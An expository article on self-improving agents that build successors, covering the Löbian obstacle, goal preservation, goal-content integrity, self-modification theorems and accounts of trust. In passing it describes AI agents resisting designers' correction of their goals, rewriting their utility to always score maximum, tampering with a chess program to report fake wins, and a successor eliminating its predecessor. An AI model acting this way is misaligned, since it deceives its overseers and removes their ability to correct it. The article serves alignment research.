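# Goal preservation and trust across generations of self-improving agents

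## Agents that build successors: the setting and the logic needed

A self-improving agent is a computer program, or a machine running one, that can design a better version of itself. Before building that version, it has to decide whether it should. The new version may reason faster and find plans the old one would have missed, but it may also do things that conflict with the old one's goals. Researchers call the new agent a successor and its builder a predecessor. A successor can build a successor of its own, and each such step is one generation.

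The predecessor needs to know whether the successor has the same goal, and whether it can verify that the successor will serve that goal without foreseeing everything the successor will do. Goal preservation holds if the two agents have the same goal, whether or not anyone can check. The predecessor has grounds for trust if it can complete the verification, so trust also depends on what the predecessor is able to work out. Two predecessors with the same goal could examine the same successor, and one might manage the verification while the other failed.

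Trust in a successor's goals is easy to confuse with trust in its conclusions. The wiki entry on tiling agents at LessWrong, a discussion site for this kind of research, presents the problem as how an agent can trust that its successors keep similar goals, but then describes trust as a formal proof that the successors' conclusions will be true. Such a proof doesn't show that the goals are preserved, because an agent could reach only true conclusions and use them to pursue a quite different goal.

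An agent can also improve itself by rewriting its own program, which is much the same decision as building a successor. If an agent running program P overwrites it with program P′, the result is the same as if it had built a second machine running P′, handed over everything it controls and switched itself off. Either way, P′ chooses every action from then on, and the agent has to judge beforehand what P′ will do. A theory of building successors therefore also covers self-modification. In practice, though, an agent that has overwritten itself cannot watch its successor or try to stop it, unlike a builder that keeps running.

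### A simple agent and two registers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff put the problem into a simple formal setting in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists as a draft. A design "tiles" if its agents approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, like identical floor tiles. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty that agents of the most straightforward design have in doing this, and it comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

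Their agent is deliberately bare. Its goal, G, is a condition on the world that is either met or not met, with no degrees in between. If the agent does nothing, the result is a harmless default, the null outcome, written ∅. The agent reasons by proving statements from a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, called T, and "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ. For any action b, let b̄ be the statement that the agent carries out b. The agent then follows this criterion of action:

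*Carry out b only if T ⊢ b̄ → G. If no action passes, do nothing and accept ∅.*

The arrow means "if … then", so the agent needs a proof that if it carries out b, the goal is met. A strong hunch or a long record of similar actions that worked is not enough. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent will not take an action that fails. However, it may pass up an action that would have achieved G because it never found the proof, and the world then stays at ∅.

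To illustrate the rule, suppose such an agent controls two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. Both start at 0, and the goal is to make the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. If one number is x, the other must be 8 − x, so x(8 − x) = 12, which rearranges to (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0. The only solutions are (2,6) and (6,2). Success earns $20, leaving the registers untouched earns $0, and any other setting costs $1000. The pair (3,5) has the right sum but a product of 15, so it costs the full $1000, which would take fifty successes to recover.

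Let b be the action of writing 2 in the first register and 6 in the second. T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and that 2 × 6 = 12, so T proves b̄ → G and the agent may take action b. An agent that cannot solve the equation leaves the registers alone and collects nothing. The rule doesn't use the dollar amounts, since G only separates success from everything else, but they begin to matter once an agent weighs probabilities.

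Suppose the agent is poor at solving equations but could build a successor that is good at it. Building the successor is an action, so the same criterion applies. The agent needs a proof that whatever the successor writes in the registers will satisfy G.

### Accepting a successor without predicting it

If the predecessor could get that proof by working out in advance what the successor would write and checking the numbers, it would not need the successor, because it could write (2,6) itself. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares make the general point that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A predecessor must therefore be able to accept a successor without predicting its exact actions. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

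People already build machines on these terms. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. They did know how the program searched the tree of possible moves and replies, and what they had designed it to find. This gave them an abstract but well-justified belief that the program's computation was aimed at winning and was good at it. They had reason to expect strong play, but no proof that it would produce any particular result, and Deep Blue had lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996.

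The principle concerns predicting all of an agent's actions in detail. A weak chess player can often see that a strong one is about to recapture a queen, but cannot foresee the whole game. A predecessor deciding whether to build a successor must judge the successor's behavior as a whole, which it likewise cannot predict in detail.

A similar situation arises for a single agent that does not change its code. A chess program deciding whether to think for another minute cannot predict which move it will find, since it would then not need the minute. Yet, as Arbital notes, it would not keep thinking if it expected the extra thinking to aim at losing. Even deciding to keep running the same program depends on an abstract judgment about what that program tends to do.

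In the formal work, the principle becomes a rule about the shape of the predecessor's reasoning: the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is some". The predecessor does not argue that the successor will write (2,6) and that (2,6) is a solution. It has to establish something general:

*For every pair (x, y): if the successor writes (x, y), then x + y = 8 and xy = 12.*

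A predecessor could establish this without knowing which of the two solutions the successor will pick. It still needs a basis for the conclusion, and the obvious one is how the successor chooses. If the successor has the same design as its predecessor, it writes a pair only after proving that the pair meets the goal. So the predecessor has to reason about proofs in general, including proofs it has not seen and perhaps could not have found.

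Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They chose proof because the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, fails to reflect the Vingean principle, and because in 2015 they thought proof was the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, however, Nada Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in verification and in large language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such proofs would establish properties of the system, but that may fall well short of showing that it will achieve a goal in the outside world.

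### Theories, proofs and soundness

Here, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a short description of the whole numbers and how to add and multiply them. A proof in a theory is a finite list of statements, where each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof line by line.

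A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one statement it does not prove, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains. If T were inconsistent, it would prove b̄ → G for every action b, and the agent's proof rule would permit it to write (3,5), or anything else, in the registers.

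A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. Every sound theory is consistent, because a contradiction is never true, but a theory that proves a false statement can still be consistent if it never proves that statement's negation.

A predecessor that reasons about its successor's proofs needs a theory in which it can state facts about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed how to do this in arithmetic by giving every statement and every proof a code number. The claim that φ has a proof in T then becomes the claim that some number codes a correct proof in T of the statement with φ's code. Logicians abbreviate this claim as □φ. We write T ⊢ φ to state, from outside T, that T proves φ, whereas □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic, which T may or may not be able to prove.

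One direction is unproblematic. If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, since T is strong enough to verify that a given proof is correct. The other direction, from "φ has a proof" to "φ", is where soundness comes in. The soundness schema for T is the family of statements

□φ → φ, one for each statement φ.

Each member reads "if T proves φ, then φ is true". The claim requires a whole family of sentences because the language of arithmetic has no formula that means "is true" for all of its own statements.

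### What a theory cannot prove about its own proofs

Two theorems limit how much of this a theory can prove about itself. Both apply to theories that have enough arithmetic to handle the coding and axioms that a computer can recognize.

The earlier of the two is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, such a system "cannot prove that the system itself is consistent", assuming that it is. In symbols, with ¬ for "not":

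If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

The statement ¬□⊥ means that T has no proof of a contradiction. A proof of this statement inside T would offer little reassurance. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound: Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasoned in the enlarged theory would still get the registers right, since a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves only correct results for sums like 2 + 6. But it would be wrong about which proofs exist, and an agent that builds successors needs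 to get that right.

Löb's theorem came out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable", and Henkin wanted to know about sentences that amount to "I am provable". Löb's answer, published in 1955, reached well beyond those sentences. A theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

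The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes this as surprising, and it is. Everything Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true, yet Peano arithmetic can prove the corresponding instance of soundness only in the trivial case where it has φ anyway. (The proof is a relative of Curry's paradox, which uses a self-referring sentence to "prove" anything at all.)

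In the register example, let φ be the false statement that (3,5) is a solution, that is, that 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12. Assume that T is consistent, so that it does not prove φ. Then the conditional "if T proves that (3,5) is a solution, then (3,5) is a solution" is true, because T does not prove that (3,5) is a solution. But T cannot prove this conditional, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that (3,5) is a solution. T can easily prove the matching conditional for (2,6), but only because it can prove directly that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

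Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The conditional □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T proves ⊥.

In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, Patrick LaVictoire (2015) explains that Löb's theorem, a result about arithmetic, comes up so often in work on self-modifying agents because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. This self-reference arises when an agent builds a successor that reasons in the same formal system, T. The agent can check any particular proof line by line, but it has no proof in T that the proofs it hasn't seen lead only to truths.

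## Goal preservation: what it takes for a successor to have the same goal

Whether a successor has the same goal as its predecessor does not depend on what either agent can prove. Suppose the register agent builds a successor that aims for two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, but the successor's program is too tangled for the predecessor to prove anything about it. The successor still has the same goal. If a fault during construction changes the 12 to a 15, the successor aims for 3 and 5, so its goal is different, even if the predecessor checked the design before building it and found nothing wrong.

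In this example it is easy to see whether the two goals are the same. Often it is harder, because "the same goal" can mean the same text, the same ranking of outcomes or the same results in practice.

### Text, ranking and results

The easiest check is whether the successor's program states the goal in exactly the same symbols, but differently worded statements can express the same goal. For example, "the numbers have sum 8 and product 12" and "one register holds 2 and the other holds 6" are true of exactly the same settings of the registers, so an agent could replace the first with the second without changing its goal.

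What stays the same in that replacement is the ranking of outcomes, meaning which outcomes the agent counts as better than which others. The register agent's ranking has only two levels, success and everything else. Many agents in the literature have a utility function instead, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and their rankings are finer. (When such an agent has to gamble, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order.)

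A looser standard is to judge a successor only by its results. A predecessor might count both (2,6) and (6,2) as success, while its successor counts (2,6) as success but (6,2) as failure. The successor always writes (2,6), which meets its predecessor's goal. Then the first register jams at 6. The predecessor would have written 2 in the second register and succeeded, but the successor finds no way to succeed and leaves the second register alone. Their goals differed from the start, but the difference didn't affect the results until the register jammed.

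An agent's results also don't reliably show which goal it has. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that any behavior is optimal for some utility function, since one can define a function that gives the maximum score whenever the agent does what it was going to do anyway. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that allow later changes, gives a condition under which two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes when they take the same action. The ranking comes closest to what people usually mean by a goal, since it covers circumstances that have not come up yet.

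### Goals that refer to their owner

A successor can have the same goal text as its predecessor and still be its rival. Salib (2024), a law professor, gives an example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. An AI system, AI1, has an objective function (the formula that scores its performance) that gives it credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. AI1 builds a more capable system, AI2, and gives it a copy of this function. AI2 gets credit only for the clips that AI2 makes.

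Suppose there is enough steel for 1,000 clips. AI1's best outcome is to make all 1,000 itself, which is worth nothing under AI2's objective. Both systems have the same goal text, but they rank outcomes in opposite order because "the clips I make" refers to a different machine in each. AI2 can raise its score by getting rid of AI1 and taking the steel, and it may well succeed because it is more capable.

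Salib acknowledges in a footnote that the problem would not arise if the objective counted every clip in the universe, whichever system made it. It would also not arise if AI1 edited the text before copying it, so that AI2's objective read "the clips AI1 makes". AI2 would then rank outcomes just as AI1 does and would help AI1 get steel. A predecessor with a self-referring goal may therefore have to change the goal's text so that its successor ranks outcomes the same way.

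Such goals also complicate the idea that rewriting oneself is much the same as building a successor. If AI1 overwrites itself with AI2, the goal survives only if "I" covers later versions of the same machine. In that case, AI2's clips count and there is no rival. If AI1 instead builds AI2 as a second machine and keeps running, AI2's clips don't count toward AI1's goal.

Salib expects self-referring goals to be the norm, because training has to reward a system for its own actions. A reward for every clip made anywhere in the world would teach it very little. On this view, the goals it learns should tend to be about its own output, and even a million exact copies of such a system would compete with one another. This inference seems hasty, because if a system is the only maker of clips in its training environment, wanting to make clips itself and wanting clips to exist, whoever makes them, earn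 the same reward. Training then gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

### One shared objective

Salib then considers a remedy. Instead of copying the objective function, AI1 could have AI2 use the same instance of it, running on the same hardware and storing its output in the same place. The two systems could run side by side, or AI1 could retrain itself and so become AI2. Either way, there is a single score, and a paperclip made by either system raises it, so the score gives them nothing to compete over.

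The remedy fails if AI1's goal is something other than a high score. During training, a system may come to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and they still do after learning how evolution works.

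Two agents can share an objective function, even the same physical copy of it, and still have different goals. For example, training might reward AI1 for making clips by bending metal, and AI1 might end up with the goal of bending metal into clips. Its successor, AI2, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting clips is faster and end up with the goal of casting them. AI2 would score higher on the shared objective, but it would be a disaster for AI1's goal because it would use up metal that AI1 would have bent.

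Salib supports this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI system to open chests. Each chest took one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. The researchers then put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys, half of which were useless, before opening the last chest. The experiment shows that misgeneralization happens, but not how often a highly capable system would end up with the wrong goal.

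AI1 might try to share its learned goal directly, but it would have to find the goal first. A learned goal is spread over billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an objective function is a piece of code that one can locate and copy. Salib argues that AI1 would be about as unable as human researchers to read the goal from those parameters.

### Why an agent would try to keep its goal

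Many researchers nevertheless expect capable agents to try hard to preserve their goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, argues that an agent does best by its utility function if it goes on maximizing that function and not a different one. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then spend its future working against everything it had cared about. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. The argument has roughly these steps:

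1. The agent has a final goal, one that it pursues for its own sake, and the goal concerns the future.
2. What the agent or its successor does later depends on the goal it has then.
3. The present goal is therefore more likely to be achieved if the later agent still has it.
4. The agent can foresee this, and it judges possible futures by its present goal.
5. So the agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal.

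The argument doesn't apply to subgoals. An agent that wants paperclips should drop its plan to buy steel if wire turns out to be cheaper. The argument also allows an agent to reword its goal. Bostrom notes that an agent might do this when its picture of the world changes, so that the goal still ranks outcomes the same way.

Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to goal preservation. One is an agent whose goal is partly about its own goals. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero, which it maximizes by overwriting that function with zero. Bostrom gives a more natural case, an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. A large utility function may also take so much storage that the agent does better by deleting parts that will probably never matter.

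The remaining exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and let others see this so that they leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its word, because partners who can verify this will offer it better deals. Others may also prefer that the agent have different goals, and the agent may benefit from obliging them. Omohundro calls the self-referring function, the storage problem and the desire for revenge "odd cases". That seems fair for the self-referring function, but commitments matter to any agent that has to bargain with others who can inspect its program.

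Goal preservation is also more complicated when an agent has several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that staying in existence may help with one of an agent's goals but does not necessarily help with the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal. An agent that wants to make clips and also wants its designers to be able to correct it has a reason to keep the first goal and a reason to let them change it.

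### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument altogether in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They grant that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, but deny that an agent makes a mistake about means and ends by giving the goal up. They argue that the agent fails to achieve the goal only after giving it up, so it never neglects the means to a goal it still has.

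A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples to argue against it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. According to Southan and colleagues, it is not irrational for her to leave the button alone. The critic replies that she makes a mistake when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is necessary for that.

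The critic seems right about Marian if wanting the wall to be blue includes caring now about how the wall looks on the second day. Southan replies in the same discussion that an agent can take its present goal into account and still regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. Whether an agent reasons like this depends on how it was built, and a commenter writes the difference formally. One agent maximizes the sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times t, where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is the agent's present way of valuing states. This agent has a reason to protect its goal. Another maximizes the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), valuing each state as it will when that state arrives, so it would do best to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve.

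Even if AI1 has every reason to pass on its fondness for bending metal, it may not know how to write it into AI2. Omohundro expects the goals of early systems to be implicit in their algorithms, and warns that a modification could subtly and permanently change them. Such a system therefore has reason to study itself carefully before it changes anything, but the study may not succeed.

### When a perfectly rational agent leaves its goal alone

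Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function, or more generally the policy, that it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of past actions and observations. At each step the agent gets a utility u between 0 and 1, and it discounts the future by a factor γ, also between 0 and 1, so that its total is

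u(step 1) + γ · u(step 2) + γ² · u(step 3) + …

The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In the model, the agent can make any modification at any time. Which modifications it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three designs.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | What it does |
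|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Present or future, with the same result | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | May modify itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Whichever one it installs | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example of the hedonistic design is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent judges futures by the new function, which gives every future the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ), so the replacement is optimal and chess no longer matters. The ignorant agent scores futures by its present goal but doesn't account for how a new policy would change its actions, so all modifications look equally good to it, including one that damages its own circuits.

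The realistic agent avoids both mistakes. It would reject the chess agent's trick, since a version of itself that is always satisfied would win fewer games. Write Q₁(h, a) for the total utility it can expect after history h if it takes action a, judged by its original utility function. Let π₁ be its original policy and πₜ the one it has at step t. The theorem states that

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

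In words, however the agent has modified itself by step t, it serves its original goal as well as the original policy would have in the same situation. Everitt and colleagues prove this by supposing that the agent is about to install a policy that would choose worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, installing that policy gives it lower expected utility than keeping π₁. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

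Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their agent's modifications are harmless however it breaks ties.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally from the start and foresee the effects of each modification. Its utility function must not reward or punish modifications themselves, and the environment must not react to them. The last two conditions exclude most of the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. For example, an agent might gain by modifying itself to value revenge if its rivals would see the change and back off, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because the environment is reacting to the modification.

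The guarantee also covers only the results along the path the agent actually takes, so the agent's ranking of outcomes can change. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes an agent that wants to make paper clips without killing anyone. Its best plan is to obtain materials and then make clips. While obtaining the materials, it could delete the ban on killing, as long as no action available at the next step would make more clips by killing someone. Its behavior would stay the same, and it would lose nothing by the standard of its original goal. But if it unexpectedly got a chance to make more clips by killing someone, its behavior would show that its goal had changed.

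The theorem also does not make the agent safe. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since this changes what the agent observes and leaves its utility function alone. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. (*Corrigibility Transformation* is about adding requirements to a goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist.) The realistic agent also has to work out how a new policy would act in every situation it might face, which conflicts with the Vingean principle when the successor is smarter than its builder.

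### When small errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but considered slightly imperfect agents. They found that misalignment can grow exponentially if the agent sometimes fails to choose the best available action, but stays within a fixed limit if the agent always chooses the action it believes is best and has slightly wrong information.

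An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available one:

Q(h, π(h)) ≥ (the highest Q that any policy could reach after h) − ε.

Suppose this holds at the start, before the agent has done anything. By step t the agent may have modified itself many times. On average, its choice at that point may be worse than what its original policy would have chosen in the same situation, and the shortfall is at most

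min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. From the first step, it counts a loss of size δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An ε-optimizer can overlook anything that counts for less than ε, so it can accept a successor that will lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached its maximum of 10, and the agent may be achieving nothing. With γ = 0.5, the possible loss reaches its maximum by step 9. Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent can actually lose this much, to within a factor of γ.

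The other imperfections are errors in what the agent knows:

- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is off by up to ε from the correct one. It loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers.
- An ε-ignorant agent has wrong beliefs about what it will observe next, with probabilities off by up to ε. It loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should. Its loss has a fixed limit too, which depends on the two discount factors.

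None of these limits depends on t. An ε-misaligned agent that otherwise reasons perfectly is a realistic agent with a slightly wrong goal, and it judges every possible successor by that goal. The agent starts with this error and passes it on, but self-modification doesn't make it worse. The agent's goal is preserved in the relevant sense, even though it was never quite the goal its designers intended.

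The exponential result describes the worst case, and it assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it from outside. Tětek and colleagues point out that someone who really does discount the future at the agent's rate has little to worry about, since by that measure the total loss is never more than ε. The loss is a problem when designers care about the long run and introduced discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

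The growing loss also may not be goal drift. Tětek and colleagues measure misalignment by how much value the agent fails to obtain. The formula is the same whether a later version loses value because it has a different goal or because it has the same goal and chooses badly.

The loss can grow because the agent only has to be an ε-optimizer at the start. If each later version were also within ε of the best choice in the situation it faced, its choice would never fall more than ε short of the original policy's. But an agent that gives almost no weight to distant losses has little reason to keep its later versions that close to optimal.

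## Trust: what it takes for a predecessor to verify a successor

Suppose two register agents both want a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and each is deciding whether to switch on the same machine as its successor. One agent has the machine's source code. Most of the code is a search routine too complicated to follow, but the last step just adds and multiplies the two numbers found, and writes them in the registers only if the results are 8 and 12. The agent can tell that the machine will never write a wrong pair, although it cannot tell whether the machine will write (2,6) or (6,2). The other agent has the machine in a sealed case and no other information about it, so it cannot rule out a wrong pair such as (3,5).

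Suppose two agents with the same goal are evaluating the same machine as a successor, but one has its code and the other has only a sealed case. Only the first agent has grounds to trust the machine. Trust therefore depends on what the particular reasoner knows as well as on the successor. If the second agent gets the code, it may come to trust the machine even though the machine hasn't changed.

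Under the Vingean principle, the predecessor has to accept the successor without foreseeing its exact actions. The literature has three main proposed justifications for this: a proof, a preference for leaving the successor as it is, or evidence that its judgment is good.

### Trust by proof

A predecessor trusts a successor by proof if it can prove, in its own theory T, that building the successor leads to the goal or to the harmless default:

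T ⊢ b̄ → (G or ∅)

Here b̄ is the statement that the predecessor builds the successor. This criterion is slightly looser than the criterion of action from the register example, which required a proof of G itself. It allows for a successor that searches for a solution, finds none, and leaves the registers at 0, since the predecessor is then no worse off than if it had built nothing.

The agent with the source code can meet this definition. Its proof can ignore the search routine and cover only the machine's last step, which is easy because checking any pair takes one addition and one multiplication. Suppose instead that the machine had no final check and wrote any pair it had proved in T to be a solution. The agent would then need a single proof that, for every pair, if T proves the pair is a solution, then it is one. T cannot prove that about its own proofs.

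Trust by proof also requires an exact description of the successor and a statement of the goal in T's language. Both are available for two registers, but it is hard to see how a goal like keeping people healthy would be stated formally.

Even a successful proof may not show that the successor can achieve G. For example, a version of the machine that searches only the numbers from 0 to 5 never writes anything, because both solutions include a 6. The predecessor can still prove that building it leads to G or ∅, even though the result will always be ∅.

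### Trust by preference

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust between agents: one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first does not prefer to do so. The definition applies to agents at the moment of a single decision, so the two can be a builder and its successor, or the same agent on two different days. It can also apply between people and AI systems, in either direction. An AI system trusts people in this sense if it is content to let them make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

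Let M be the set of modifications that the predecessor could make, U its utility and E its expectation, meaning the average over what it thinks might happen. It trusts the successor relative to M if, for every modification m in M,

E(U if it leaves the successor alone) ≥ E(U if it makes modification m).

As Demski and colleagues say, a claim of this kind has to be relative to a specific set of modifications. The register payoffs show how much depends on the set. Suppose a machine has no final check, and the predecessor thinks it has a 99% chance of writing a solution and a 1% chance of writing a wrong pair. Leaving it alone is worth

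0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1000 = $9.80.

If the only possible modification is to switch the machine off, which is worth $0, the predecessor leaves it running and so trusts it. It would switch the machine off if the chance of a wrong pair were above 1 in 51. Suppose the predecessor can also add a free final check that blocks the wrong pairs. This would raise the value to $19.80, so the predecessor prefers to add the check and no longer trusts the machine as it stands. If the check cost $12, the modified machine would be worth only $7.80, and the predecessor would trust the original again. If no modifications were possible, the predecessor would trust every successor, however bad, because it would have no alternative to prefer.

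So the machine without a check can pass the test of preference but fail the test of proof, because the predecessor cannot prove that wrong pairs never occur. The predecessor has a proof that the machine that searches only up to 5 is harmless, but this machine fails the test of preference because the predecessor would much rather extend the search to 10 and collect $20.

Trust under this definition also depends on how the predecessor judges modifications. Among the three designs Everitt and colleagues compared, the hedonistic agent would want to replace even a perfect successor's goal with one that any numbers satisfy, so it would not trust that successor. The ignorant agent sees all modifications as equally good and never prefers to make one, so it trusts every successor. Not wanting to change a successor is a good sign only if the predecessor understands what the changes would do and judges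 them by its present goal.

Trust by preference requires the predecessor to have expectations about the successor's behavior as a whole, but not a proof about each action. Demski and colleagues sketch theorems on when agents of certain designs trust their own later decisions in this way.

### Trust by evidence

Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog, starts from how people treat the opinions of wise colleagues. A colleague's judgment is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, but new considerations can overturn it. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgments in much the same way. On this account, a predecessor trusts a successor if it gives weight to the successor's judgment but remains ready to set it aside.

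Suppose the sealed machine has solved 1,000 problems like this one without a mistake. If the predecessor started with no idea of the error rate, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a mistake on the next problem at 1 in 1,002. That is well below 1 in 51, so it makes sense to let the machine go ahead. But suppose the machine announces its answer before writing it, and the answer is (3,5). The predecessor multiplies 3 by 5, gets 15 and stops the machine. Both decisions were right given what the predecessor knew at the time.

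If this happens to a predecessor that relies on proof, it has already proved that the machine announces only solutions, so (3,5) means that something in T is false, perhaps an axiom about how the hardware works.

Christiano argues that people trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have seen how reliable they are, not because they have an axiom telling them to. Someone who learns "I give Y a 49% chance, and Y is true" starts believing Y. Christiano accepts that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it has learned when it does, but doubts that formal techniques for licensing successors are promising unless they improve an agent's predictions.

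Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, use a more exact condition, which they take from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues. It is called total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X, on learning that the successor expects X to be at least t) ≥ t.

For example, if the predecessor learns that the successor expects a profit of at least $10, it comes to expect at least $10 too. Despite the name, the condition covers only what the predecessor would think if it learned the successor's opinion and nothing else, so the predecessor can still multiply 3 by 5 and change its mind.

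Total trust connects evidence with preference. If two agents have the same utility function and face the same options, one prefers to let the other make every possible decision exactly when it totally trusts the other. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a world that has two possible states, a and b. One bet wins 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and another bet does the opposite. An agent that considers the states equally likely expects to gain 0 from either bet. A second agent assigns 80% probability to state a when the world is in state a, and 90% to state b when it is in state b. The second agent is never certain, but it always picks the winning bet, so the first agent expects to gain 1 by letting it choose.

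Someone can want to hand over a decision without being content with the agent that will make it. In another example from Demski and colleagues, the decision is whether to buy a bet on rain. A forecaster gives rain a 60% chance whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it isn't, and the person deciding knows this. Whatever the bet costs, she does at least as well by leaving the decision to the forecaster as by deciding alone. But if a bet that pays $1 costs 90 cents, the forecaster turns it down even when it is going to rain, so she would rather have a bolder forecaster. If she could make the forecaster bolder, she would not trust it by Demski and colleagues' definition.

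These results assume that both agents have coherent probabilities and maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built from neural networks.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski (2024) describes AI alignment as the study of how to build trustworthy systems, and tiling as the study of how one mind can trust another. A successor is trustworthy if it will serve its predecessor's goal, whether or not anyone knows that it will. The sealed machine is trustworthy because it contains the final check, but a predecessor without the machine's code or record has no reason to believe this, so it leaves the machine off and forgoes $20. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that people may likewise reject an AI system's better judgment in favor of less reliable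 human reasoning.

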